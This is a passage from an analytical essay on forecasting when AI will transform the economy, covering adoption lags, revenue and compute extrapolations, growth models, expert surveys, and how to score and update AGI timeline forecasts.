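People took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 39% of American adults under 65 had used it within two years of ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20% two years after becoming widely available, and personal computers about 20% after three years. AI companies' revenue has also grown unusually fast. However, the same researchers estimated that AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Starting to use AI is easy because people already own the computers and phones they need, so fast adoption is weak evidence that they will quickly rebuild their work around it.

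AI companies can avoid many of the delays other organisations face because they use their own systems. They don't have to buy the system or persuade outside customers to trust it, and they employ the people who built it. In a 2023 exchange with Cotra and Erdil, Kokotajlo argued that much of the work of making a product goes into suiting the general public, so AI companies could use new capabilities internally much sooner. If so, AI could speed up AI research before most other firms have adopted it.

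Kokotajlo also expected AI to automate much of the work that delays products. A capable AI agent could connect old databases, write training material and test software it had written to replace an existing program, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign a factory. The software company's experience gives some support for this, since AI took over most of the first reading of code within months of reviewers becoming overloaded.

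AI can't accept legal liability or make a regulator approve something. Organisations can remove a bottleneck by checking less rather than by automating the check. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that 79% of the merged AI-assisted pull requests it examined in open-source projects had received no outside review or comment. A hobby project can risk skipping review more easily than a bank can.

New firms could shorten the lag further because they have no old processes to replace. If they undercut established firms, AI can spread through an industry even when most of those firms never learn to use it well. This is more likely in software or marketing than in electricity supply or hospitals, where a new competitor needs licences and expensive equipment.

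### A low, middle and high deployment lag

We can roughly estimate the lag as the time from when AI can do a kind of work reliably at an acceptable price to when it does about half of that work across the economy. This excludes the time from a first demonstration to a reliable product.

**The low estimate is two years.** The software company reached its target in ten months under very favourable conditions, and the estimate allows about another year for other firms to follow. Cotra described a similar delay with earlier language models, saying that the products of 2023 were about as good as she had expected for 2021. For the whole economy to move this quickly, AI would have to do most of the integration work and firms would have to let it check much of its own output.

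**Middle: 8 years.** The Census figures allow a simple extrapolation. If adoption follows an S-shaped logistic curve, the odds that a firm uses AI grow by a constant ratio. They rose from 0.18/0.82 to 0.22/0.78, or by 28%, in eight months. The time until half of firms use AI is then:

8 months × ln(0.78/0.22) / ln 1.28 ≈ 41 months

That is around the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release. Adding a year for firms to change how they work makes the estimate eight years. An error of one percentage point in the 22% would move the date by roughly a year. The estimate may be too short because using AI at all is much easier than giving it half of the work. It may be too long because it counts from the release of a chatbot that could do little of a firm's work unaided, and firms have more reason to hurry when AI can do a whole job.

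**The high estimate is 25 years.** Electric motors took about 40 years from the first power stations to supply half of factory power, but only a little over 20 years from 1899, when the technology was more mature. The later starting point is closer to the definition here, and 25 years allows some extra time for changes in law. A lag this long is plausible for work that needs new buildings, equipment or regulation.

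The middle figure fits office work in ordinary firms better than it fits the whole economy. The lag could be a few months inside AI companies, while hospitals and construction firms could take decades to adopt the same system. The lag probably also depends on what the AI can do, because AI that can do nearly every job could do much more of the integration work than AI that can only write code.

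## From a capability date to an economic date

One way to forecast when AI will change the economy is to add a lag to a capability date. A forecaster can also extrapolate the growth in AI spending, calculate when there will be enough computing power to run a workforce of AIs, or use a model that connects AI progress, investment and output.

### Extrapolating revenue

No benchmark tracks how much remote work AI can automate, so Erdil argued in April 2025 that revenue is the most reliable trend to extend. He first estimated the value of remote work. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, which would put the worldwide total at $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

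He then asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion a year. Nvidia publishes accounts every quarter, and its customers include large technology companies as well as AI laboratories. Reaching that figure would take seven to eight years at a constant growth rate, but centuries if revenue kept rising by the same number of dollars each quarter.

Erdil thought the constant growth rate was too optimistic because fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year from 1990 to 2000, rising from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but it was still below $10 trillion in 2025. He preferred to assume that the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten.

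Nvidia's latest results allow an updated, illustrative calculation. Revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 103% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That is $463 billion a year, so reaching $20 trillion takes a 43-fold increase, or 5.43 doublings. At 103% a year, one doubling takes 0.98 years. If the growth rate falls by 30% per doubling, each doubling takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as long as the last, and the total is:

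0.98 × (1.43^5.43 − 1) / (1.43 − 1) ≈ 13.6 years

| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | Years to $20 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | Early 2032 |
| 15% | 7.9 | 2034 |
| 30% | 13.6 | 2040 |
| 50% (the same number of dollars added each year) | 41 | 2067 |

If the growth rate falls smoothly instead of after each doubling, the third row becomes about 16 years.

So far, growth has sped up instead of slowing. NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the same quarter a year earlier, up 62%. Over the next year the growth rate rose to 103%, while Erdil's preferred path would have had it fall. Extending the 62% rate from October 2025 would have put the date at the end of 2034, so one year of results moved the constant-growth date by almost three years. It could easily move back. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company forecasts revenue of $130 billion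 for the next quarter, up 12% from the quarter before. Four such quarters in a row would mean growth of 59% a year.

Chip revenue is an imperfect proxy, because companies buy chips for work they hope AI will do later. In late 2025, frontier AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, compared with $228 billion for Nvidia. The gap shows how much of Nvidia's revenue depends on expectations, though it doesn't prove that buyers are overspending, because cloud providers and other firms also earn money from AI. If AI falls short of those expectations, chip sales could fall even while people use AI more.

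AI companies' revenue is closer than Nvidia's to what customers pay for AI's work. In late 2025 it was growing about 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate it would reach $20 trillion by late 2030, before Nvidia's. But if growth slowed by 30% per doubling, it wouldn't reach $20 trillion until about 2064, long after Nvidia's, because it started much lower and had ten doublings to go. The date under the 30% rule therefore depends heavily on whose revenue the forecaster extends, and nobody has shown that the rule fits either one.

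The $20 trillion threshold is also doubtful. Revenue is price times quantity, and competition could push the price of AI's work far below the wages it replaces. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of the present wage bill, customers would pay only $2 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue would reach that figure in about two years at its current growth rate. At that point, revenue alone would not show whether AI was doing all remote work cheaply or a tenth of it at full price.

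Revenue has an advantage over benchmark scores because it shows that customers have already decided to pay. A forecaster who extrapolates AI companies' revenue shouldn't add the full deployment lag afterwards, because the trend already includes much of it.

### Counting the chips that AI workers need

In his second calculation, Erdil estimated when there would be enough chips to match human brains, using his figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each brain. If the price of computation keeps falling at its present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then provide:

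3 × 10²⁰ × 10¹³ / (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP per second

That is around ten times the computing power of all human brains, and Erdil considers it a good default date for AI's work to start mattering more to the economy than people's work.

This threshold is much higher than remote work alone requires. Suppose, for illustration, that the $20 trillion goes to people who earn $40,000 a year on average. That would be 500 million people working about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, whereas chips can run all the time. The table starts from the 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 and assumes that the total doubles every year.

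| What the chips have to match | FLOP per second | Increase since 2024 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million remote workers, during working hours | 1.2 × 10²³ | 30-fold | End of 2029 |
| The same workers, around the clock | 5 × 10²³ | 125-fold | End of 2031 |
| All human brains | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2,000-fold | End of 2035 |
| Erdil's figure for 20 years ahead | 10²⁶ | 25,000-fold | Mid-2039 |

Doubling every year is a modest assumption for the next few years, since Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 110% in the year to October 2026 and each dollar buys more computation over time. This assumption is much less safe for the 2030s. If Erdil's figure for the brain is ten times too high or too low, the first three dates move by 3.3 years.

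Erdil accepts that AI workers will have advantages over people. A company can train one AI and run many copies, and it can use them to replace its most productive staff rather than its average ones. He replies that AI already has these advantages, yet its revenue per leading chip is only about as much as the average person produces. He expects that to change once AI has automated much of the economy, and wouldn't be surprised if revenue per chip fell before 2030.

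Counting chips gives an earliest date at best. Having enough chips for 500 million AI workers achieves little if the AI can't do the work, and some chips will be used to train new models. That date could also be too late, because a better algorithm might do a person's job with a hundredth of the computation.

### A model of computing power, investment and growth

Investors buy more chips when AI earns more, and more chips lead to better AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, a three-part model that includes this feedback.

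- **AI development.** Money buys computing hardware and pays for research into better chips and algorithms, which together determine effective compute. Research has diminishing returns, and expanding the supply of chips faster costs more per chip.
- **Automation.** More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks.
- **Production.** Chips that aren't training models run "digital workers". These workers, together with people, capital and natural resources, produce output, and some of that output pays for more AI.

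The share of tasks that AI can do, *f*, depends on the effective compute *C* available for the largest model, with an allowance for letting the model work longer:

*f* = 1 − (1 − *f*₀) × (log₁₀ *T* − log₁₀ *C*) / Δ

Here *T* is the effective compute at which AI can do every task, *f*₀ is the share of tasks it can do at the start, and Δ is the number of orders of magnitude between the point where *f* starts to rise and *T*. For example, if *f*₀ is 10% and Δ is 6, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 15% of tasks. A smaller Δ makes automation more sudden.

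An imaginary planner then divides the world's output between investment and consumption to make people as well off as possible over time. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so scarce human work limits output.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world growth can still exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do 50% to 70%. The model's default settings gave growth of 23% in 2027. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, said this figure had them "practically falling out of our chairs". Potlogea and Ho, who helped build the model, also think growth that fast that year is extremely unlikely.

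They tried three changes to make the results more realistic: investors capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt whether AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lose a task to AI never move to another. With all three changes, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

The model's predictions for investment are easier to check than its predictions for growth, and they are badly wrong. The planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, while commitments to Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, total $500 billion. Adding the first two changes lowers the starting share of output invested only from 24% to 15%. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between modelled and actual investment partly as evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they acknowledge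 that investors may know something the model leaves out. Because the timing of automation depends on this investment, the model's dates aren't usable as forecasts. Its estimate of how fast the economy grows at a given level of automation is less affected.

The percentages in that estimate refer to tasks that AI is able to do, and the model has no separate delay for firms to adopt it. The model also assumes that AI without a body can replace people in physical work, and that any task can be automated with enough computing power. But it leaves out some things that would speed up growth, chiefly AI's effect on research outside computing. Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the results aren't its own forecasts. It also warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best plan, and advises users to check whether a surprising result holds when they change the settings slightly.

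*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic working paper, presents a newer model that separates AI's capability from its use. It traces three paths for the American economy to 2030. The details here come partly from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

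| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Firms use it for 4% of all tasks | GDP is 1.6% larger in 2030, and growth is less than half a point higher |
| Substantial | It can do half of knowledge work, mostly on its own, but firms don't yet use it for all of that | Growth is twice the normal rate |
| Extreme | It beats people at nearly every knowledge task and does almost all of that work | Growth reaches 15% a year |

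Twice the normal rate is about 4%, far below what Potlogea and Ho found. The comparison is inexact because knowledge work is only part of all work, but slower adoption is one reason for the difference.

### When growth might speed up

In *Disagreements on AGI timelines* (March 2025), Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, discussed when economic growth would pass 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. They disagreed about how soon AI could do ordinary work, but agreed that it will affect growth mainly by doing such work on a huge scale, because society spends little on mathematicians and laboratory scientists.

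Erdil saw rapid progress in mathematics and programming but much slower progress in carrying out plans. His example was Claude, which took about 72 hours to get out of a cave in the video game *Pokémon Red*, though it could have explained the route. That evidence is weaker now that AI agents have completed software projects lasting days. Erdil also said AI companies' revenue growth had changed his mind more than AI's results in mathematics had.

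Barnett separated capability from growth more explicitly. For AI that matches people at everything and runs on 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, he gave only a 70% to 80% chance that growth would pass 30% a year. This doubt delays the median date for such growth considerably. If the chance is 75%, growth above 30% becomes more likely than not only when the probability of the capability reaches 0.5/0.75, or 67%. Barnett's median was 10 to 15 years away for the capability and 20 years or slightly more for growth above 30%.

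Economists expect much less. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups to forecast American GDP growth, first with no conditions and then assuming "rapid" AI progress. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. The table shows median forecasts of average yearly growth.

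| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' 80% interval for the last column runs from 1% to 7%, so even the top of that range is less than half the growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Their reasons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, include slow adoption, an ageing population and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some also noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

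Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI will progress. Better capability forecasts would therefore settle only the smaller part of the disagreement.

The forecasts for the 2040s are hard to explain by adoption lags alone. If AI can outdo people at most tasks in 2030, it has plenty of time to spread by 2045, even with an eight-year lag. The economists must also expect lasting bottlenecks, very long lags, or a boom that comes and goes in the 2030s. The survey would have missed such a boom because it asked only about two five-year periods.

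Conventional estimates of AI's effect are smaller still. In *The economic impact of AI*, Oxford Economics expects AI to raise American productivity by about 3.5% over the next decade, or a third of a percentage point a year. Karger and colleagues cite a Penn Wharton Budget Model estimate that AI will make GDP 1.5% larger by 2035, and an OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. By contrast, Sevilla and Edelman extended Epoch AI's trends in *AI in 2040* and projected 10% growth by 2035, which they joked people in AI would consider far too low.

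### Adding a lag to a capability date

Most forecasters publish only a capability date, so readers have to add the economic lag themselves. This illustration uses the earlier equal mixture of a trend model and Erdil's curve, counted from the end of 2026. Its 25th percentile for AGI is 2031, its median 2038 and its 75th percentile 2068. For the lag, it uses the earlier estimates of 2, 8 and 25 years for AI to do about half of the work it is capable of.

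| AGI arrives | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 8 years | Lag of 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 2031 | 2033 | 2039 | 2056 |
| Middle: 2038 | 2040 | 2046 | 2063 |
| Late: 2068 | 2070 | 2076 | 2093 |

To turn these sums into percentiles, the forecaster needs a probability for each lag and an assumption about how the lag relates to the capability date. Suppose the 8-year lag has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each. The next table combines these lags with the whole mixture under three assumptions about that relationship.

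| Event | 10th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2029 | 2031 | 2038 | 2068 |
| Wide use, if the lag is independent of the date | 2036 | 2039 | 2054 | 2080 |
| Wide use, if early AGI has the short lag | 2031 | 2033 | 2046 | 2076 |
| Wide use, if early AGI has the long lag | 2041 | 2046 | 2054 | 2073 |

If the lag is independent of the AGI date, the median date for wide use is 2054, 16 years after the median for AGI. Adding the middle lag of 8 years to the AGI median would give 2046, which is too early. The short lag is 2 years and the long lag is 25, so long lags delay the median by more than short lags advance it. Including the lag raises the chance of a date after 2100 only from 18% to 20%.

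Early capability dates probably go with short lags, because some causes affect both. If AI learns messy, poorly documented work easily, it will reach AGI sooner and fit into firms faster. Early adoption also brings in the revenue that pays for the next generation of chips. And if AGI comes early because AI is speeding up its own development, it may soon be good enough to do much of the integration work itself.

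Preparation has the opposite effect. If AGI arrives in 2030, firms, courts and electricity grids will have had little time to get ready. By 2060 they will have used weaker AI for decades, and robots may already be common, so adopting AGI could be quick. Preparation probably outweighs the causes that connect early dates with short lags for work that needs new laws, buildings or machines, but those causes seem stronger for office work, where weak AI already gives firms a reason to reorganise.

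The choice matters most for anyone planning for an early change. It moves the 10th percentile date for wide use by ten years, from 2031 to 2041, but the 75th percentile by only three years.

Wide use may not lead to explosive growth. If we apply a 75% chance that it does, the middle of Barnett's range, to the row with independent lags, the median for growth above 30% a year is 2064, ten years after the median for wide use. The chance of such growth by 2100 is then about 60%.

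## Checking a forecast and updating it

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because forecasters don't yet have a track record on AGI dates to calibrate against. Forecasters can still test the assumptions behind a date and check shorter-term predictions as they come due.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs within their plausible ranges and recording how much the result changes. In an extreme case, Kwa, writing for METR, noted that changing the time-horizon input could move the AI Futures Model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

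Partly because of this weakness, the AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In its simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles every *d* months, so the wait for an automated coder is:

months = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Here *u* is today's uplift and *U* is the uplift an automated coder would give. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5, which give 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

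| Change | Reason for trying it | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Today's uplift is 1.04 | His rough lower bound, from METR's second experiment | 44 | April 2030 |
| Today's uplift is 4 | Average estimate by Anthropic's staff in April 2026 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | The project's reading of Anthropic's staff surveys | 15 | November 2027 |
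| Doubling takes 10 months | Illustrative | 42 | February 2030 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | Median in the full AI Futures Model | 25 | September 2028 |

This method's forecast depends heavily on today's uplift and hardly at all on the milestone's exact threshold. A good randomised trial of uplift inside an AI company would therefore improve the forecast more than further debate about what counts as an automated coder.

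Kwa found, surprisingly, that labour's share of AI research barely affects the date in his model, because labour and computing power are both growing quickly. Changing one input at a time can also miss combinations that matter, such as steep diminishing returns and slow automation, which together push his date past 2036. Varying the inputs also can't reveal the effect of anything the model leaves out.

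### Backtesting

A forecaster backtests a model by running it from an earlier date, using only what people knew then, and comparing the output with what followed. This hardly works for Kwa's model, because AI did little research before 2025.

Cotra's biological anchors forecast is now old enough for a similar check. It's too early to judge her date for transformative AI, but her estimate of algorithmic progress has already proved too low. According to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, the blogger nostalgebraist had warned that her elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and gave algorithmic progress as an example.

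Checking a published forecast in this way is more convincing than a backtest, because someone who builds a model today already knows the history and can adjust the model until it fits. Even without such adjustment, a good fit may be weak evidence for a forecast. For example, titotal's two curves matched METR's data about equally well but predicted completely different futures.

### Scoring probabilities

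A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* expects a score of:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest when *p* = *q* and gets worse if the forecaster exaggerates or hedges.

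Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, made forecasts for 2025. Three of the questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in a given area. OpenAI raised the rating in all three areas.

| Risk area | Median forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.16 |
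| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.12 |
| Average | | 0.26 |

Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. But three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill. If the stated probabilities had been right, the expected average would have been 0.23, so luck could explain the difference. A question about persuasion never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

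Forecasts can't be given Brier scores unless they come with probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, but these came without probabilities. How impressive a 48% hit rate is depends on how bold the predictions were, and readers can't tell how likely the forecasters thought each one was.

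A forecaster can check an AGI timeline by treating each year as a separate yes-or-no question and scoring the years as they pass. This is a slow way to tell which of two rival forecasts is better. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave top-expert-dominating AI a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029. Suppose a sceptic gave it 5%. If it hasn't arrived by then, that outcome was 1.3 times as likely on the sceptic's forecast (0.95/0.72), which is very weak evidence against Kokotajlo's. If it has arrived, that outcome was 5.6 times as likely on Kokotajlo's forecast (0.28/0.05).

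### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The *AI 2027* scenario contains many predictions for the years before its dramatic events, partly so that its authors could check them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast events moved compared with each numerical prediction. Its overall estimate was about 65% of the scenario's pace.

OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, ahead of the $18 billion the scenario predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real programming problems, was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. The authors had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they now put the lead at two months at most.

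The overall pace depends on how the grader averages the predictions. Weighting each one equally gives 0.75 instead of 0.65, because 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The result also depends on which version of the forecast the grader uses for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected run of the forecast's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

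In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The group had meanwhile dropped its oldest predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that AI sped up. To turn a pace into a date, the forecaster divides the time an event takes in the scenario by the pace. Something that happens 20 months into the scenario takes 27 months at 75% of the pace and 33 months at 60%. The group uses this method to estimate that an automated coder will arrive in mid-2027 or early 2028.

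Grading a scenario differs from scoring a probability distribution. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario roughly followed the team's most likely year, and Kokotajlo's median was already later. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is therefore compatible with the team having been well calibrated. It is also weak evidence about the scenario's boldest claim, that automated research will cause an explosion in AI's abilities during 2027, because someone who expected progress to stall in 2028 could have made the same predictions for 2025 and 2026.

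The authors graded their own predictions, though they admit clear failures. They expected China's government to have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and they overestimated how much the American public would worry about AI. Another test may be hard to apply, because a central run of their old model gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, far longer than METR's tasks could reliably measure in May.

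### Hits and misses by other forecasters

The survey that Epoch AI reviewed shows a similar mixture of good and bad predictions.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
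| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion a year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents forecast most benchmark results well but revenue badly. The revenue figure they were given was out of date, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion.

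Epoch AI found that the half of respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Accuracy about next year's benchmarks is therefore a poor way to choose between short and long timelines, because two people can agree on every score and still disagree about how much work will remain once AI has achieved them.

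Erdil's record shows the same problem. AI's olympiad gold and its revenue came about three times as fast as in the median scenario he described in 2023. Shortening his 40-year median by the same factor would give about 13 years. He shortened it only to 30, because he had never expected mathematics or revenue to be the main obstacle. He had predicted that AI would be valuable but hard to fit into an ordinary job, and that part of his forecast has held up much better.

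Cautious forecasters have generally underestimated progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent results suggest that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. Even Cotra, who came third in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, had decided by early March 2026 that her mid-January time-horizon forecast was clearly too low (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She first concluded that it already had, then found the case more ambiguous on closer inspection.

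Older forecasts were worse, and they erred in the opposite direction. In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts', and both groups most often chose a date 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in. This is a good reason to distrust a date based only on the forecaster's expertise. It is a weaker reason to distrust forecasts based on measured trends, which were rare then, but those forecasts have not correctly predicted AGI's arrival either.

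### Updating by likelihood ratio

A forecaster who learns something new should multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the event is coming) / P(evidence if it isn't)

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil did this in the 2023 exchange. Kokotajlo sketched a scenario that ended in superintelligence. After each stage, all three gave their own probability of AGI by 2027.

| Stage | Planned date | Event | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
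|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Early 2024 | A better model than GPT-4 can read a screen, type and click | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | Late 2024 | It becomes a general assistant as popular as ChatGPT | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | Early 2025 | A larger model plays some unfamiliar games decently at the first attempt | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | Late 2025 | AI keeps learning from its customers' work, and AI researchers become about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
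| 5 | Early 2026 | AI does nearly all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | Late 2026 | Superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reaching stage 4 moves Kokotajlo from 70% to 90%. His odds go from 7:3 to 9:1, so his likelihood ratio is 9 ÷ (7/3), or about 3.9. Cotra's ratio is 3 and Erdil's is about 2.4. The ratios are fairly similar, and most of the remaining disagreement comes from their starting probabilities. If Erdil had used Kokotajlo's ratio at stage 4, he would have reached only 40%.

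At stage 5, Erdil's ratio jumps to 44, while the other two have ratios of just over 2. He had taken "doing all the work by itself" to mean that AI could run the whole company, which he already considered AGI. He said that if AI could do only the research, he might hardly update at all. How he read that ambiguous phrase therefore mattered more than all the earlier stages combined.

The same reasoning applies when an expected event fails to happen. A forecaster who would become more confident in short timelines if the event happened on time must become less confident if it doesn't. Suppose that at stage 3 Kokotajlo gave stage 4 an even chance of arriving on time. His 70% estimate must equal the average of his two possible later estimates, so if stage 4 arriving on time would raise it to 90%, a delay must lower it to 50%.

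The scenario has run late. Kokotajlo later explained that it was a thought experiment about a year faster than his median forecast. ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser to book a trip, came out in July 2025. Few people adopted it, although programmers took to coding agents quickly. Productivity is harder to judge. Among Anthropic's heaviest users of Claude Code, the median estimate of coding uplift was 1.25 in September 2025, and a wider staff survey averaged 4 the following April. Kokotajlo's estimate for August 2026 was 2, so that part of stage 4 probably arrived up to a year late. AI still doesn't learn continually from its customers the way he described. Stage 5 hasn't happened either, since METR found when it visited Anthropic in autumn 2026 that researchers there seldom left AI to work alone.

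The stage 4 row therefore doesn't give a current probability. Its percentages are conditional on every part of the stage having arrived on time, with two years left. A late, partial version is weaker evidence for AGI by 2027, although it may still be strong evidence for AGI by 2032.

Forecasters shouldn't multiply likelihood ratios for evidence that has a common cause. If one much better model raises a benchmark score, a company's revenue and its programmers' speed, and each observation has a ratio of 3, treating them as independent gives a combined ratio of 27, when the right figure could be little more than 3.

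### Observations that should change a forecast

These would move the date of the capability, and with it the economic date:

- **Reliable success on long, messy projects.** Such projects have no automatic check, and the success should hold at 80% or higher. Several more years of gains on tidy tasks alone would point to a later date.
- **Fast learning of something unfamiliar.** Erdil said he would update substantially if AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at a first-person shooter within about an hour of play.
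- **Measured uplift inside AI companies.** Randomised trials count for much more than staff surveys. If uplift stopped growing for a year, the dates in the sensitivity table would move later by at least that much.
- **Research that speeds up without more computing power.** This would support software-only acceleration, which Kwa's model doesn't need and the fastest forecasts rely on.

These would move only the economic date:

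- **More finished output from firms that already use AI.** Releases, settled claims and completed designs are better evidence than the number of firms with a subscription.
- **Changes in who may approve a decision.** A law that lets AI prescribe a drug shortens the lag even if the AI is no better than before.
- **A shorter delay between a model's release and its routine use in ordinary firms.** Hospitals and insurers are more informative than software companies, which adopted AI early.
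- **Rising pay and long queues for work that AI can't do.** A shortage of electricians, for example, would suggest that bottlenecks are limiting output.
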